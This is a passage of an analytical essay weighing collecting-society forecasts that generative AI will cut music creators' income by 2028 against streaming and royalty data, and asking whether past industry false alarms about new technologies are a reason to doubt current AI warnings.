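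In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy found it hard to learn much from any of this work, including the study it had paid for. Many old forecasts are vague, and few include the forecaster's level of confidence. A high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Mullins found that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Open Philanthropy was not convinced by how the study modelled guessing.

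Unlike Sousa and Ulrich, most of these forecasters were not asking for a law, and they usually had to say when something would happen. The people who warned of ruin rarely gave a date, so they had 15 years to be right. Even so, on the raw count they did no better than the economic forecasters, who were right 19% of the time.

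## Current forecasts of what AI will cost musicians

Sousa and Ulrich gave no dates, but current warnings to songwriters about AI include a year and a percentage. The best-known comes from CISAC, the world body of the societies that collect fees for songwriters and publishers, as ASCAP does in America. *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which CISAC commissioned from the consulting firm PMP Strategy, estimated that AI could put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. The loss would be €4 billion that year and €10 billion over five years. In 2028, music made entirely by AI would bring in about 20% of the revenue of traditional streaming services and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license ready-made tracks for advertisements, videos and television programmes.

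The German and French societies, GEMA and SACEM, had already paid the research firm Goldmedia for a similar forecast covering their own countries. *AI and Music*, finished in January 2024, estimated that up to 27% of creators' income would be at risk by 2028.

| | CISAC forecast | GEMA and SACEM forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | PMP Strategy | Goldmedia |
| Area | World | Germany and France |
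| Share of income at risk in 2028 | 24% | up to 27% |
| Loss in 2028 | €4 billion | €950 million |
| Total loss to 2028 | €10 billion | €2.7 billion |
| Main evidence | About 50 interviews, plus workshops with CISAC's members | 16 interviews, a survey of members, and the societies' own payment data |

Both are advocacy forecasts. CISAC says it commissioned its study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring" to AI companies, and it tells policy makers to "act urgently". GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, said in *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* that the world figures confirmed the earlier ones. This is weak confirmation because GEMA belongs to CISAC, and the two firms that did the studies relied heavily on what people in the collecting societies and the music trade told them. Unlike Sousa, though, the firms showed how they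 reached their conclusions.

### How the figures were built

PMP Strategy started with the money that CISAC's members collect and divided it into streams such as digital services, television and radio, and live and background music. It forecast each stream to 2028 as if AI did not exist, using past trends. It then estimated how much of each stream AI music would take:

lost income = forecast income without AI × share taken by AI music

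The share was 30% for digital services, and 22% both for television and radio and for live and background music. These percentages came from the interviews and workshops. PMP Strategy had little other evidence, since nobody in 2024 had measured how much listening AI tracks were attracting. But the people at the workshops stood to gain from a high number, and the 24% depends on their guesses.

Goldmedia used the same method and assumed that income would otherwise have kept growing at its average rate for 2017 to 2022. Its survey received 15,073 replies, and 71% of respondents feared that AI could stop music creators from making a living. But only 5.2% of the societies' members replied, and worried members were probably more likely to reply.

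Less than a quarter of the €4 billion loss would come from music streaming. PMP Strategy expected creators' share of streaming revenue to fall from 8.2% to 6.4%, which would cost them about €0.9 billion in 2028. The rest would come from settings where people hardly notice the music, such as shops, social media videos, games and cheap television programmes.

The study also implies a very high displacement rate. AI music would earn more than €11 billion from streaming in 2028, of which only €1.4 billion would be new money. Almost 90% of its earnings would therefore replace income from human music, compared with an upper bound of 22% for home taping in the 1980s. A high rate is plausible because AI tracks on a streaming service mostly take a share of the existing royalty pool.

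The figure for music libraries covers a much broader market than the name suggests. In the detailed results, AI takes 57% of a segment that covers all music for business customers, including shops, brands and social media. The study's estimate for AI's part is €5 billion, so the whole segment would be worth nearly €9 billion. By comparison, Goldmedia cites a forecast of only $2 billion for stock music in 2028.

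### How far short of ruin

Neither study predicts ruin, which would require creators to lose half their income. The 24% is a cut from the roughly €16 billion that PMP Strategy expected creators to earn in 2028 without AI, which would leave them about €12 billion. CISAC's members collected €12.59 billion for music in 2024, up 7.2%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. That growth implies they collected about €11.7 billion in 2023. So if the forecast came true, creators would still collect slightly more euros in 2028 than in 2023, though a little less after inflation.

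Composers who write for music libraries are in a much worse position. Goldmedia cites a forecast that the stock-music market will grow from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $2 billion in 2028. If AI takes 60% of the market by then, human composers' income would fall from about $1.3 billion to $0.8 billion, a loss of 38% before inflation and nearly half after it. An average for all songwriters would hide most of this loss.

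The figures also leave out most of what performers earn. They count only the money that societies collect for songs, not session fees, concert fees or performers' royalties from recordings. PMP Strategy excluded voice cloning because it mainly concerns performers' rights. Goldmedia warned that digital instruments could mean fewer jobs for session players, but gave no number.

### Uploads and listening

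The best public data on AI music come from Deezer, a French streaming service with software that detects tracks made entirely by AI. Wendel (2026) reported for the company, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that in October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. They accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, faked to collect royalties. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a reason to emphasise how many AI tracks are uploaded. Its low figure for listening is more credible because it doesn't help that business.

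Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives another estimate of supply, that almost 40% of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI. "Used AI" is a looser description and could include songs people wrote and sang themselves with some help from software.

The table shows how fast AI music's share would have to grow to reach 20% in 2028. The Deezer rows cover two years of growth, and the PMP Strategy row covers three.

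| Starting point | Share at the start | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| PMP Strategy's projection for 2025 | 5% of revenue | 1.6 times a year |
| Deezer, upper figure | 3% of streams | 2.6 times a year |
| Deezer, lower figure | 1% of streams | 4.5 times a year |
| Deezer, if 85% of the plays are fake | 0.15% to 0.45% of streams | 7 to 12 times a year |

On Deezer's figures, AI music is well behind forecast. More uploads alone are unlikely to make up the difference, because AI's share of new tracks can at most double. For AI music to catch up, people would have to start choosing AI tracks much more often, or services would have to start playing them to listeners.

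That second possibility is one reason Deezer is a poor guide to streaming worldwide. It keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its own playlists, and it plans to let users hide them from search results before the end of 2026. PMP Strategy's forecast assumed that services would instead fill playlists for studying or exercise with AI tracks to save on royalties. A service that did so could have a far higher share than Deezer.

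People who use other services seem to come across AI music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from competitors in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI track in their playlists. But one track in a collection of hundreds may earn almost nothing, so this is better evidence of exposure than of earnings.

Streams are also an imperfect measure of revenue. Deezer pays nothing for plays it identifies as fraudulent, but a service that fails to detect such plays pays for them. A play in a rich country usually earns more than one in a poor country. People can also listen to AI songs without using a streaming service. In July 2024 users of Suno, a program that turns a typed description into a finished song, were making about 860,000 tracks a day, or six million a week. Streaming services were receiving only about a million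 new songs a week, so most of Suno's output presumably never reached them.

Total streaming revenue may also turn out smaller than PMP Strategy's projections of €43 billion for 2025 and €57 billion for 2028. Advanced Television's *Paid music subscriptions reached 865m in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Futuresource that consumers spent €41.2 billion on recorded music in 2025, with 86% of it, or about €35 billion, going to streaming. Part of the gap may be advertising revenue, which consumers don't pay directly. But if the smaller figure is right, and streaming grows at the 8.6% a year that Futuresource found for the whole market, it will reach only about €45 billion in 2028. AI music could then take its 20% share and still earn less than PMP Strategy forecast.

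### Income and jobs so far

Creators' income has kept rising. CISAC's members collected €15.5 billion for all kinds of creative work in 2025, 11.3% more than in 2024 (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*). About 52% of the increase came from counting an American body, The Mechanical Licensing Collective, for the first time. Without it, growth would have been about 5.4%, slightly slower than in 2024.

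| Music income, 2025 | Amount | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | €6.57 billion | +27.9% (about +12% without the new member) |
| Live and background music | €3.87 billion | +7.7% |
| Television and radio | €3.31 billion | about −3% |

This growth is weak evidence against the forecast, which put most of the losses in later years. By PMP Strategy's figures, AI should have cost creators about €0.3 billion in streaming income in 2025, or about 2% of what the societies collected for music. A loss that small would not show up in the totals. Income from television and radio did fall, as forecast, but broadcasters could be paying less because they are losing audiences to streaming. Income from live and background music grew, but a good year for concerts could hide a loss of income from shops.

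Publishers' revenue also rose, by almost 10% to $12.2 billion, according to an estimate by the research firm MIDiA (Schlinger, 2026, *Midia sieht starkes Wachstum im Music Publishing*). Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for the industry's growth because of higher streaming prices, devoted fans and live music (Houghton, 2026, *Goldman Sachs 2026 Music Report*).

Nobody seems to have measured AI's effect on musicians' jobs. A freelance composer who gets fewer calls from advertising agencies doesn't appear in any count like the one the theatre musicians' union kept. UK Music's *This Is Music 2026* (2026) describes a British industry that "continues to grow" and asks the government not to "give AI a free pass", but some composers may be getting less work even as the industry grows.

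The limited evidence on library and advertising music comes from individuals. The film composer Michael Beckmann told Goldmedia that many people starting out in poorly paid work, such as background music for documentaries, were "already losing their jobs". Goldmedia thought AI was probably already replacing some human background music. About half of the advertising and library music composers it surveyed had used AI. Some of them may be keeping their work by producing more of it for less money, which would not show up in a count of lost jobs.

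### Licences and lawsuits

Both forecasts are conditional. CISAC's summary describes losses "in an unchanged regulatory framework", with AI companies paying creators nothing for the songs they use to train their models.

That condition has partly changed. The three major record groups sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024. In late 2025 Universal and Warner settled with Udio, and Warner settled with Suno, on terms that included licences for new AI services. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in GEMA's favour that OpenAI had infringed copyright in German song lyrics, though OpenAI could still appeal.

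American law has not settled whether training an AI model is fair use. All of the US music industry's copyright suits against AI companies depend on that question, according to *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers* (Cooke, 2026). The industry has also filed a brief in a separate case against OpenAI, brought by authors and newspapers, that raises the same question. Björn Ulvaeus, the Abba songwriter and president of CISAC, said in May 2026 that AI was "moving faster than the rules that protect creators" (CISAC, 2026).

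Licences would compensate creators but would not necessarily prevent the loss that the studies describe. A shop that replaces its background music with AI tracks stops paying for human songs even if the AI company has paid for its training data.

### People who doubt the threat

Clear dismissals of AI music by industry figures are hard to find, though such views often go unrecorded. The closest is a result from Goldmedia's late 2023 survey of GEMA and SACEM members, in which 38% disagreed that AI music was increasingly replacing music made by humans and 26% agreed. Younger members were less likely to agree. But the question was about the present, and some of those who disagreed must also have been among the 71% who feared for creators' livelihoods.

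Goldmedia considered AI unlikely to match the experience and value of professional lyricists, "at least in the short term". It gave no date or way to measure value, so the forecast is too vague to score.

Some people in the music industry see AI as a complement. The electronic musician Jean-Michel Jarre, a former president of CISAC, called it "an opportunity for creators", but said Europe needed rules to protect their rights.

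In a test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 9,000 people heard two AI songs and one real one, and 97% could not tell them apart, which suggests that listeners may not reject AI music for sounding worse. If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, random guessing would have succeeded about one time in eight, so people did worse than chance. The choice of songs may explain that, since three songs can't represent music in general. People may still care whether music is made by AI even if they can't hear the difference. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out music made entirely by AI, though Weber's experience with sound film is a reason not to rely on stated preferences.

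### What would count in 2028

The table counts a forecast as correct if at least three quarters of the predicted change happens and the evidence points mainly to AI as the cause. Taken literally, the forecasts would hold even if no income were lost, because income can be "at risk" and never disappear, and "up to 27%" includes zero. But the societies have presented the figures as real expectations. Holzmüller, for example, said that authors "will therefore lose up to 24 per cent of their income". It is therefore reasonable to hold the societies to their numbers, with some allowance for error.

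| Forecast for 2028 | Borne out at | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI music takes 20% of streaming revenue | 15% or more | Payments by several of the largest services, excluding fake plays |
| AI music takes 60% of library revenue | 45% or more | What business customers spend on music |
| Creators worldwide lose 24% | 18% or more | Societies' music income, compared with an estimate of it without AI |
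| German and French creators lose 27% | 20% or more | The same for GEMA and SACEM |

A smaller loss would count as "not borne out". If the loss were larger, people could still dispute its cause if there had also been a recession or a change in royalty rates.

Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) covers what the services propose to pay American songwriters from 2028 to 2032. The new royalty rates would begin in 2028, the year on which the forecasts depend, so a fair count would adjust for them. It would also leave out The Mechanical Licensing Collective and list any licence fees from AI companies separately.

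Excluding the collective, CISAC's members collected roughly €13.2 billion for music in 2025. To match the forecast, that total would have to fall noticeably, to about €12 billion, by 2028. If it grew by 7% a year, it would pass the €16 billion that PMP Strategy expected without AI, and the forecast would look wrong. This comparison is rough because the study's chart appears to start from about €10 billion in 2023, well below the €11.7 billion that CISAC's later figures imply.

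Comparisons between sources of income would be better evidence of AI's effect than totals, as comparisons were for the Washington cinemas in 1931. If AI is taking creators' income, royalties from background music in shops should fall behind royalties from concerts. Human songs should also lose a larger share of the money on services that recommend AI tracks than on services that hide them.

The societies will probably publish their 2028 figures in late 2029. If courts or legislators in the largest markets force AI companies to pay creators before then, the condition will no longer hold, and the forecasts of lost income will be too vague to score unless the losses have already happened. Private settlements like those with Suno and Udio don't change the law, so they would not excuse a failed forecast.

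## Whether past false alarms are a reason to doubt claims about AI

Courts have to rule on AI companies long before anyone can check the forecasts for 2028. Meanwhile, some people judge the new warnings by the old ones. The American digital-rights group EFF (2026) described fears about AI as the latest wave in a history "rife with copyright panics". The record producer Robin Millar argued in *Artists must stop fearmongering* that AI is no more of a threat to music than drum machines were in the 1980s.

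The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People in threatened trades have often predicted that a new technology would ruin them.
2. Ruin seldom followed.
3. Warnings about AI are of the same kind.
4. So warnings about AI deserve little belief.

### The argument at its best

Lemley's essay contains the best version of the argument that past false alarms justify doubt, partly because he claims less than most people who make it. He wrote that the content industry has a "Chicken Little problem". If an industry predicts disaster whenever a new technology threatens its business, people can be forgiven for not believing it the next time. He accepted that each of these technologies had reduced some kinds of income, but argued that each had also created new ones. Video recorders and DVD players, for example, had earned the film and television industries $30 billion by 2002.

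This also suggests why sincere people might keep making the same mistake. A trade's accounts show the income it may lose, but not the income from a product that nobody is selling yet.

*What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and ‘Market Floods’* (Slater and Sinnreich, 2025) applies this reasoning to the fear that AI will flood the market with cheap work. Publishers once feared that paperbacks would drive serious authors out of business, but successful authors earned extra money by selling the paperback rights to books they had already written. Slater and Sinnreich also cite former Spotify economist Will Page's estimate that more music now comes out in a day than in all of 1989. Yet investors are paying more for the catalogues of famous artists.

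The catalogue prices are good evidence that old hits can keep their value even when a lot of new music comes out. They are much weaker evidence about musicians with no hits to sell, who have the most to fear from cheap competition.

### Whose false alarms

Terry Hart, who writes the blog Copyhype, replied that Lemley had treated every industry and every technology as part of one long story. Publishers, painters and television companies have little in common except copyright.

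False alarms should count only against the groups that raised them. Record companies have warned about cassettes, MP3s and now AI, so the charge of raising false alarms fits them fairly well, but not composers of library music, who have no such history. The theatre musicians' union's one famous warning, about jobs, was correct.

Hart also doubted that any content industry had seriously claimed that people would stop making new work, and he called that claim a straw man. He was too generous, because Sousa came close to making it when he warned about unpaid composers, as did Yetnikoff when he warned about creative activity, although both warnings were conditional on the law.

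Hart also complained that opponents of stronger copyright exaggerate, with talk of censorship and of jails full of children. EFF's article, a recent example, predicts that if courts let publishers use copyright against AI competition, "Art doesn't get created, ideas are never expressed". EFF has filed briefs in two of the AI cases, so its forecast is also advocacy, and Slater spent 15 years on Google's public policy team. If a motive and a history of exaggeration were enough to dismiss a warning, judges would have to dismiss warnings from both sides.

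### Losses that people stopped minding

About 15% of the music trades' scoreable predictions of ruin came true, so "seldom" is a fair description. But people who use this record to doubt claims about AI tend to choose their examples badly. Millar cites Napster as a panic that came to nothing, but American record companies later lost about 70% of their inflation-adjusted revenue. EFF and Slater and Sinnreich both rely on Sousa and Valenti, whom critics of copyright were already quoting 20 years ago.

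A trade can also recover too late to help the people in it. Hart cites Liebowitz's estimate that record sales took nearly 25 years to recover from the arrival of radio. Peters (2025), in *The Past is Prologue*, quotes a federal judge in a file-sharing case who was reassured that "time and market forces" had often restored the balance after a new technology. But the growth of streaming would have done little for a record-shop owner who had gone bankrupt ten years earlier, in 2005.

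*The Doomers Were Right* (2025), an essay by the blogger algon33, goes further and argues that many warnings now treated as jokes were accurate. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses bred revolutionaries, and books reduced people's ability to recite long poems from memory. According to the essay, people laugh at these warnings because they no longer value what they lost. It accepts that the benefits outweighed the losses and that the forecasters got many details wrong.

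The essay mostly asserts its examples without measurements, and they were chosen to make a point, as Lemley's were. But it describes one part of music's history well. Americans bought about 94% fewer pianos per person in 2007 than in 1909. Sousa was wrong about the 15 years after his own essay, and the phonograph was only one possible cause of the later decline. He would probably have considered that decline a disaster, but hardly anyone does today. Cinema audiences likewise kept buying tickets after the orchestras had gone.

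A change in values can alter the verdict on a claim about taste or the quality of music, because people who grew up with a technology are likely to judge such claims by what they now enjoy. It can't alter a verdict about jobs or income, since an organist who lost a theatre job in 1930 lost it whether or not anyone missed the organ.

### What a list of failures can prove

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked what people's past, mistaken fear of coffee could prove about AI. The example shows that warnings can be wrong, but that rebuts only someone who claims to be certain. It may also remind people of many similar mistakes, but other examples, such as tobacco and lead in petrol, would remind them of dangers that were ignored for too long. Using past false alarms as a rule of thumb would require showing that they are more common than ignored dangers.

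A third possibility is that each example is a small piece of evidence. Alexander replies that this depends on how the speaker found it. A listener would learn a little about how often warnings fail from an example picked at random from all past warnings, but learns almost nothing from one that somebody went looking for, since everyone already knew that at least one warning had failed.

Alexander found the same weakness in an argument he liked. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks advanced AI is dangerous, often mentions that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The example shows only that experts can be wrong to call something impossible.

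This criticism applies less to the music argument, because a count of 13 claims is better evidence than a story about coffee. But that is true only for people who use the whole count, including the warnings that came true. The count also leaves out most of the dangers that the trades never mentioned, so it can't show whether false alarms are more common than missed dangers.

### An alarm at nearly every technology

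Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trade meets 100 new technologies and 20 of them ruin it. The trade warns about nearly all 100, dangerous or not.

| | Trade warns | Trade stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology ruins the trade | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Technology does not ruin the trade | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Of the 91 warnings, 72 are false alarms, or 79%. Anyone who looked only at that figure might take the next warning as a sign that the technology is harmless. But before the trade said anything, the chance of ruin was 20 in 100, or 20%. After a warning it is 19 in 91, or 21%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

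odds of ruin after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if ruin is coming ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

Here the odds that a technology is dangerous are 20 to 80, or 0.25, before any warning. The trade warns about 95% of dangerous technologies and 90% of harmless ones, so a warning raises the odds to 0.25 × 0.95/0.90, or about 0.26, which is a 21% chance.

The listener has learned almost nothing from the warning, and certainly has no reason to think ruin is less likely. The warning would be such a reason only if the trade warned about a larger share of harmless technologies than of dangerous ones. If it had warned about only ten of the 20 dangerous technologies but still warned about 72 of the 80 harmless ones, the chance of ruin after a warning would be 10 in 82, or 12%. Nothing in the music record suggests that the trades' judgment was that bad.

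Silence from this trade would be more informative than a warning. The trade stays silent about nine technologies and only one of them ruins it, so the chance of ruin after silence is 11%.

Lemley is therefore right that nobody has to believe such a trade just because it is worried. But a listener who stops believing the warning should go back to the 20%, not to zero, and then look for better evidence. Joseph Weber's warning about sound film was worth believing because anyone could compare the prices of an orchestra and a loudspeaker. Similarly, the prices an advertising agency pays for a composer's track and an AI track are useful evidence, whoever points them out.

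### Copying old work and making new work

The argument also holds only if AI is the same kind of threat as the earlier technologies. Phonographs, radios, cassettes and MP3 files all delivered music that people had written and performed, so somebody still had to make the original. But a program like Suno produces a song that no person has performed.

Lemley (2024) states this difference clearly in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, writing that generative AI is "not about copying existing works but about creating new ones" and that it supplies endless new material at almost no cost. He still thinks that creators' fears echo those of earlier generations of workers, and that banning a disruptive technology has never been the right answer. He discloses that he represents Stability AI in copyright lawsuits.

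The distinction between making new work and copying old work helps AI companies in court, because making new work seems less like piracy. But it weakens the historical argument, since most of the false alarms were about machines that copied or delivered old work. Some people on the other side emphasise copying. *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?* (Vázquez, 2025) compares the way AI companies gather songs for training with file sharing. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company may copy songs to train a model that then produces new ones. The new songs matter more than the copying for a forecast of income, because they compete for listeners.

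Two American judges disagreed about this competition in 2025, in cases brought by book authors. Judge Vince Chhabria said no other use of copyrighted work "has anything near the potential to flood the market", according to Legal Newsline. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had presented no real evidence that this was happening. Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, according to the law firm Fenwick. The comparison is reasonable as a view of what copyright is for, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to authors' incomes, because a school takes years to produce one writer, who then has to earn a living.

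David Arditi's *Artificial Intelligence and Music* (2026) is useful evidence because Arditi distrusts the record companies. He thinks they predict disaster from each new technology until they can profit from it, and that Warner's settlement with Suno fits this pattern. But he thinks AI is different, because it is a technology for creating music and not only for distributing it. He expects record companies and producers to use it to employ fewer people. His example is the producer Timbaland, who uses Suno and can make thousands of tracks on a laptop without hiring anyone else for the studio.

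Brookings' *Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a position much friendlier to AI companies. It predicts that the main conflict will be between content companies and their own workers, with technology companies less involved. If so, warnings about AI could be right about the people record companies hire even if they are wrong about the companies themselves.

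### Drum machines, sound film and the choice of class

The drum machine, Millar's example, is one of the closest precedents for AI because it let a producer make a new rhythm track without a drummer. Slater and Sinnreich describe the musicians' union's fear that synthesizers and drum machines would replace players, and reply that musicians used the new instruments creatively and the industry kept growing. Neither fact shows what happened to session drummers. Nobody seems to have counted their jobs before and after the drum machine arrived, so the precedent can't support either side.

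The expected rate of ruin therefore depends heavily on which past cases AI belongs with. The table shows the rate for four possible groups of cases, after the earlier correction of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each.

| AI is most like | Past cases | Borne out | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that copy or deliver human work | All the scoreable music claims except Weber's | 1 of 12 | 14% | 3–32% |
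| Devices for copying without paying | Cassettes and MP3s | 1 of 4 | 33% | 8–66% |
| Machines that replace players | Sound film | 1 of 1 | 67% | 22–97% |
| Automation in general | Bessen's 271 occupations | 1 of 271 | 0.7% | 0.1–1.7% |

The estimate for sound film is mostly an assumption, because two of its three cases are imaginary. It would fall to 50% if the unmeasured fear of drum machines were counted as a false alarm, and rise to 75% if that fear were counted as correct.

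The figure for automation is so low partly because Bessen counted only occupations that disappeared completely, and included many occupations that nobody had warned about. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) suggests using the movement of workers out of farming, and later out of manufacturing, as precedents instead. These help us imagine how large a change could be, but they can't provide a rate, because people remember them for their size.

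Someone who thought AI equally likely to resemble a copying machine or sound film would average the two estimates, 14% and 67%, and get about 40%. That is twice the estimate for all 13 music claims, and the difference comes entirely from the judgment about what AI resembles.

It makes more sense to choose a historical comparison for each claim about AI than for AI as a whole. Sound film, which delivered recorded music, ruined theatre musicians because their employers could buy the recording instead and audiences did not object enough to stop that. A composer of background music for advertisements is in much the same position, unlike a famous singer, whose devoted fans are paying for that particular singer. The earlier disputes over copying are probably a better guide for record companies, which own old recordings and can license them to AI firms.

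### Income, jobs and catastrophe

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the broadest version of the argument in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He listed fears that AI would kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs and cause crippling inequality, and compared them to earlier panics about electric light, cars and radio. These claims about AI need different kinds of evidence, and the music industry's past predictions are relevant to only some of them.

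The record of past warnings is most informative about the income of particular trades, because most of the warnings that can be checked against figures were about sales. But those warnings predicted ruin, and CISAC's forecast that creators could lose 24% of their income is much less extreme. The failure of predictions of total collapse is therefore only weak evidence against it.

The record is less informative about jobs. Theatre work is the only case with a good count of the musicians a technology displaced, and one case can show that such a loss is possible but not how common it is. The record is even less informative about the claim that AI will take everyone's job, because the musicians who lost their theatre jobs could look for work in trades that sound film had not affected.

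The music industry's record can't be used to judge predictions of human extinction. No songwriter or record company in it predicted extinction, and the decline of sheet music has no plausible connection with the dangers that worry AI researchers. Counting past warnings is also a biased way to test predictions of extinction. If one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so any list people can read will contain only failures. Alexander adds that this problem doesn't apply to smaller disasters, and that some prophecies of mass death did come true.

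### Forecasters who were too slow

People who warn about a technology don't always exaggerate how fast it is moving. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains why the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts to earlier dates that November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given an effect that large less than a 4% chance.

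All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Other forecasters made the same mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of those problems.

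These errors are a good reason to reject the rule that alarming forecasts about AI are always too early. They are much weaker evidence about musicians' income, because they concern what AI can do rather than what people will pay for. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now. There is a similar gap between AI's abilities and its economic effect in music, where Deezer receives huge numbers of AI tracks that hardly anyone plays.

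The errors also don't show that the next forecast will be too slow. The group's best-known scenario was too fast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. The November forecast also depends more on METR's estimate than on any other evidence, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

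Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow AI development, so their forecast serves a cause, as Sousa's did. Unlike Sousa, they give dates and probabilities and publish their mistakes, so readers can check their claims more easily and have more reason to take them seriously.

If they are right, the music industry's track record will be a poor guide even to AI's effect on jobs. When Washington's cinemas dismissed their musicians in 1930, one man went to work as a lawyer and another put more time into his advertising business. AI that could do all white-collar work would compete with them in those jobs too.
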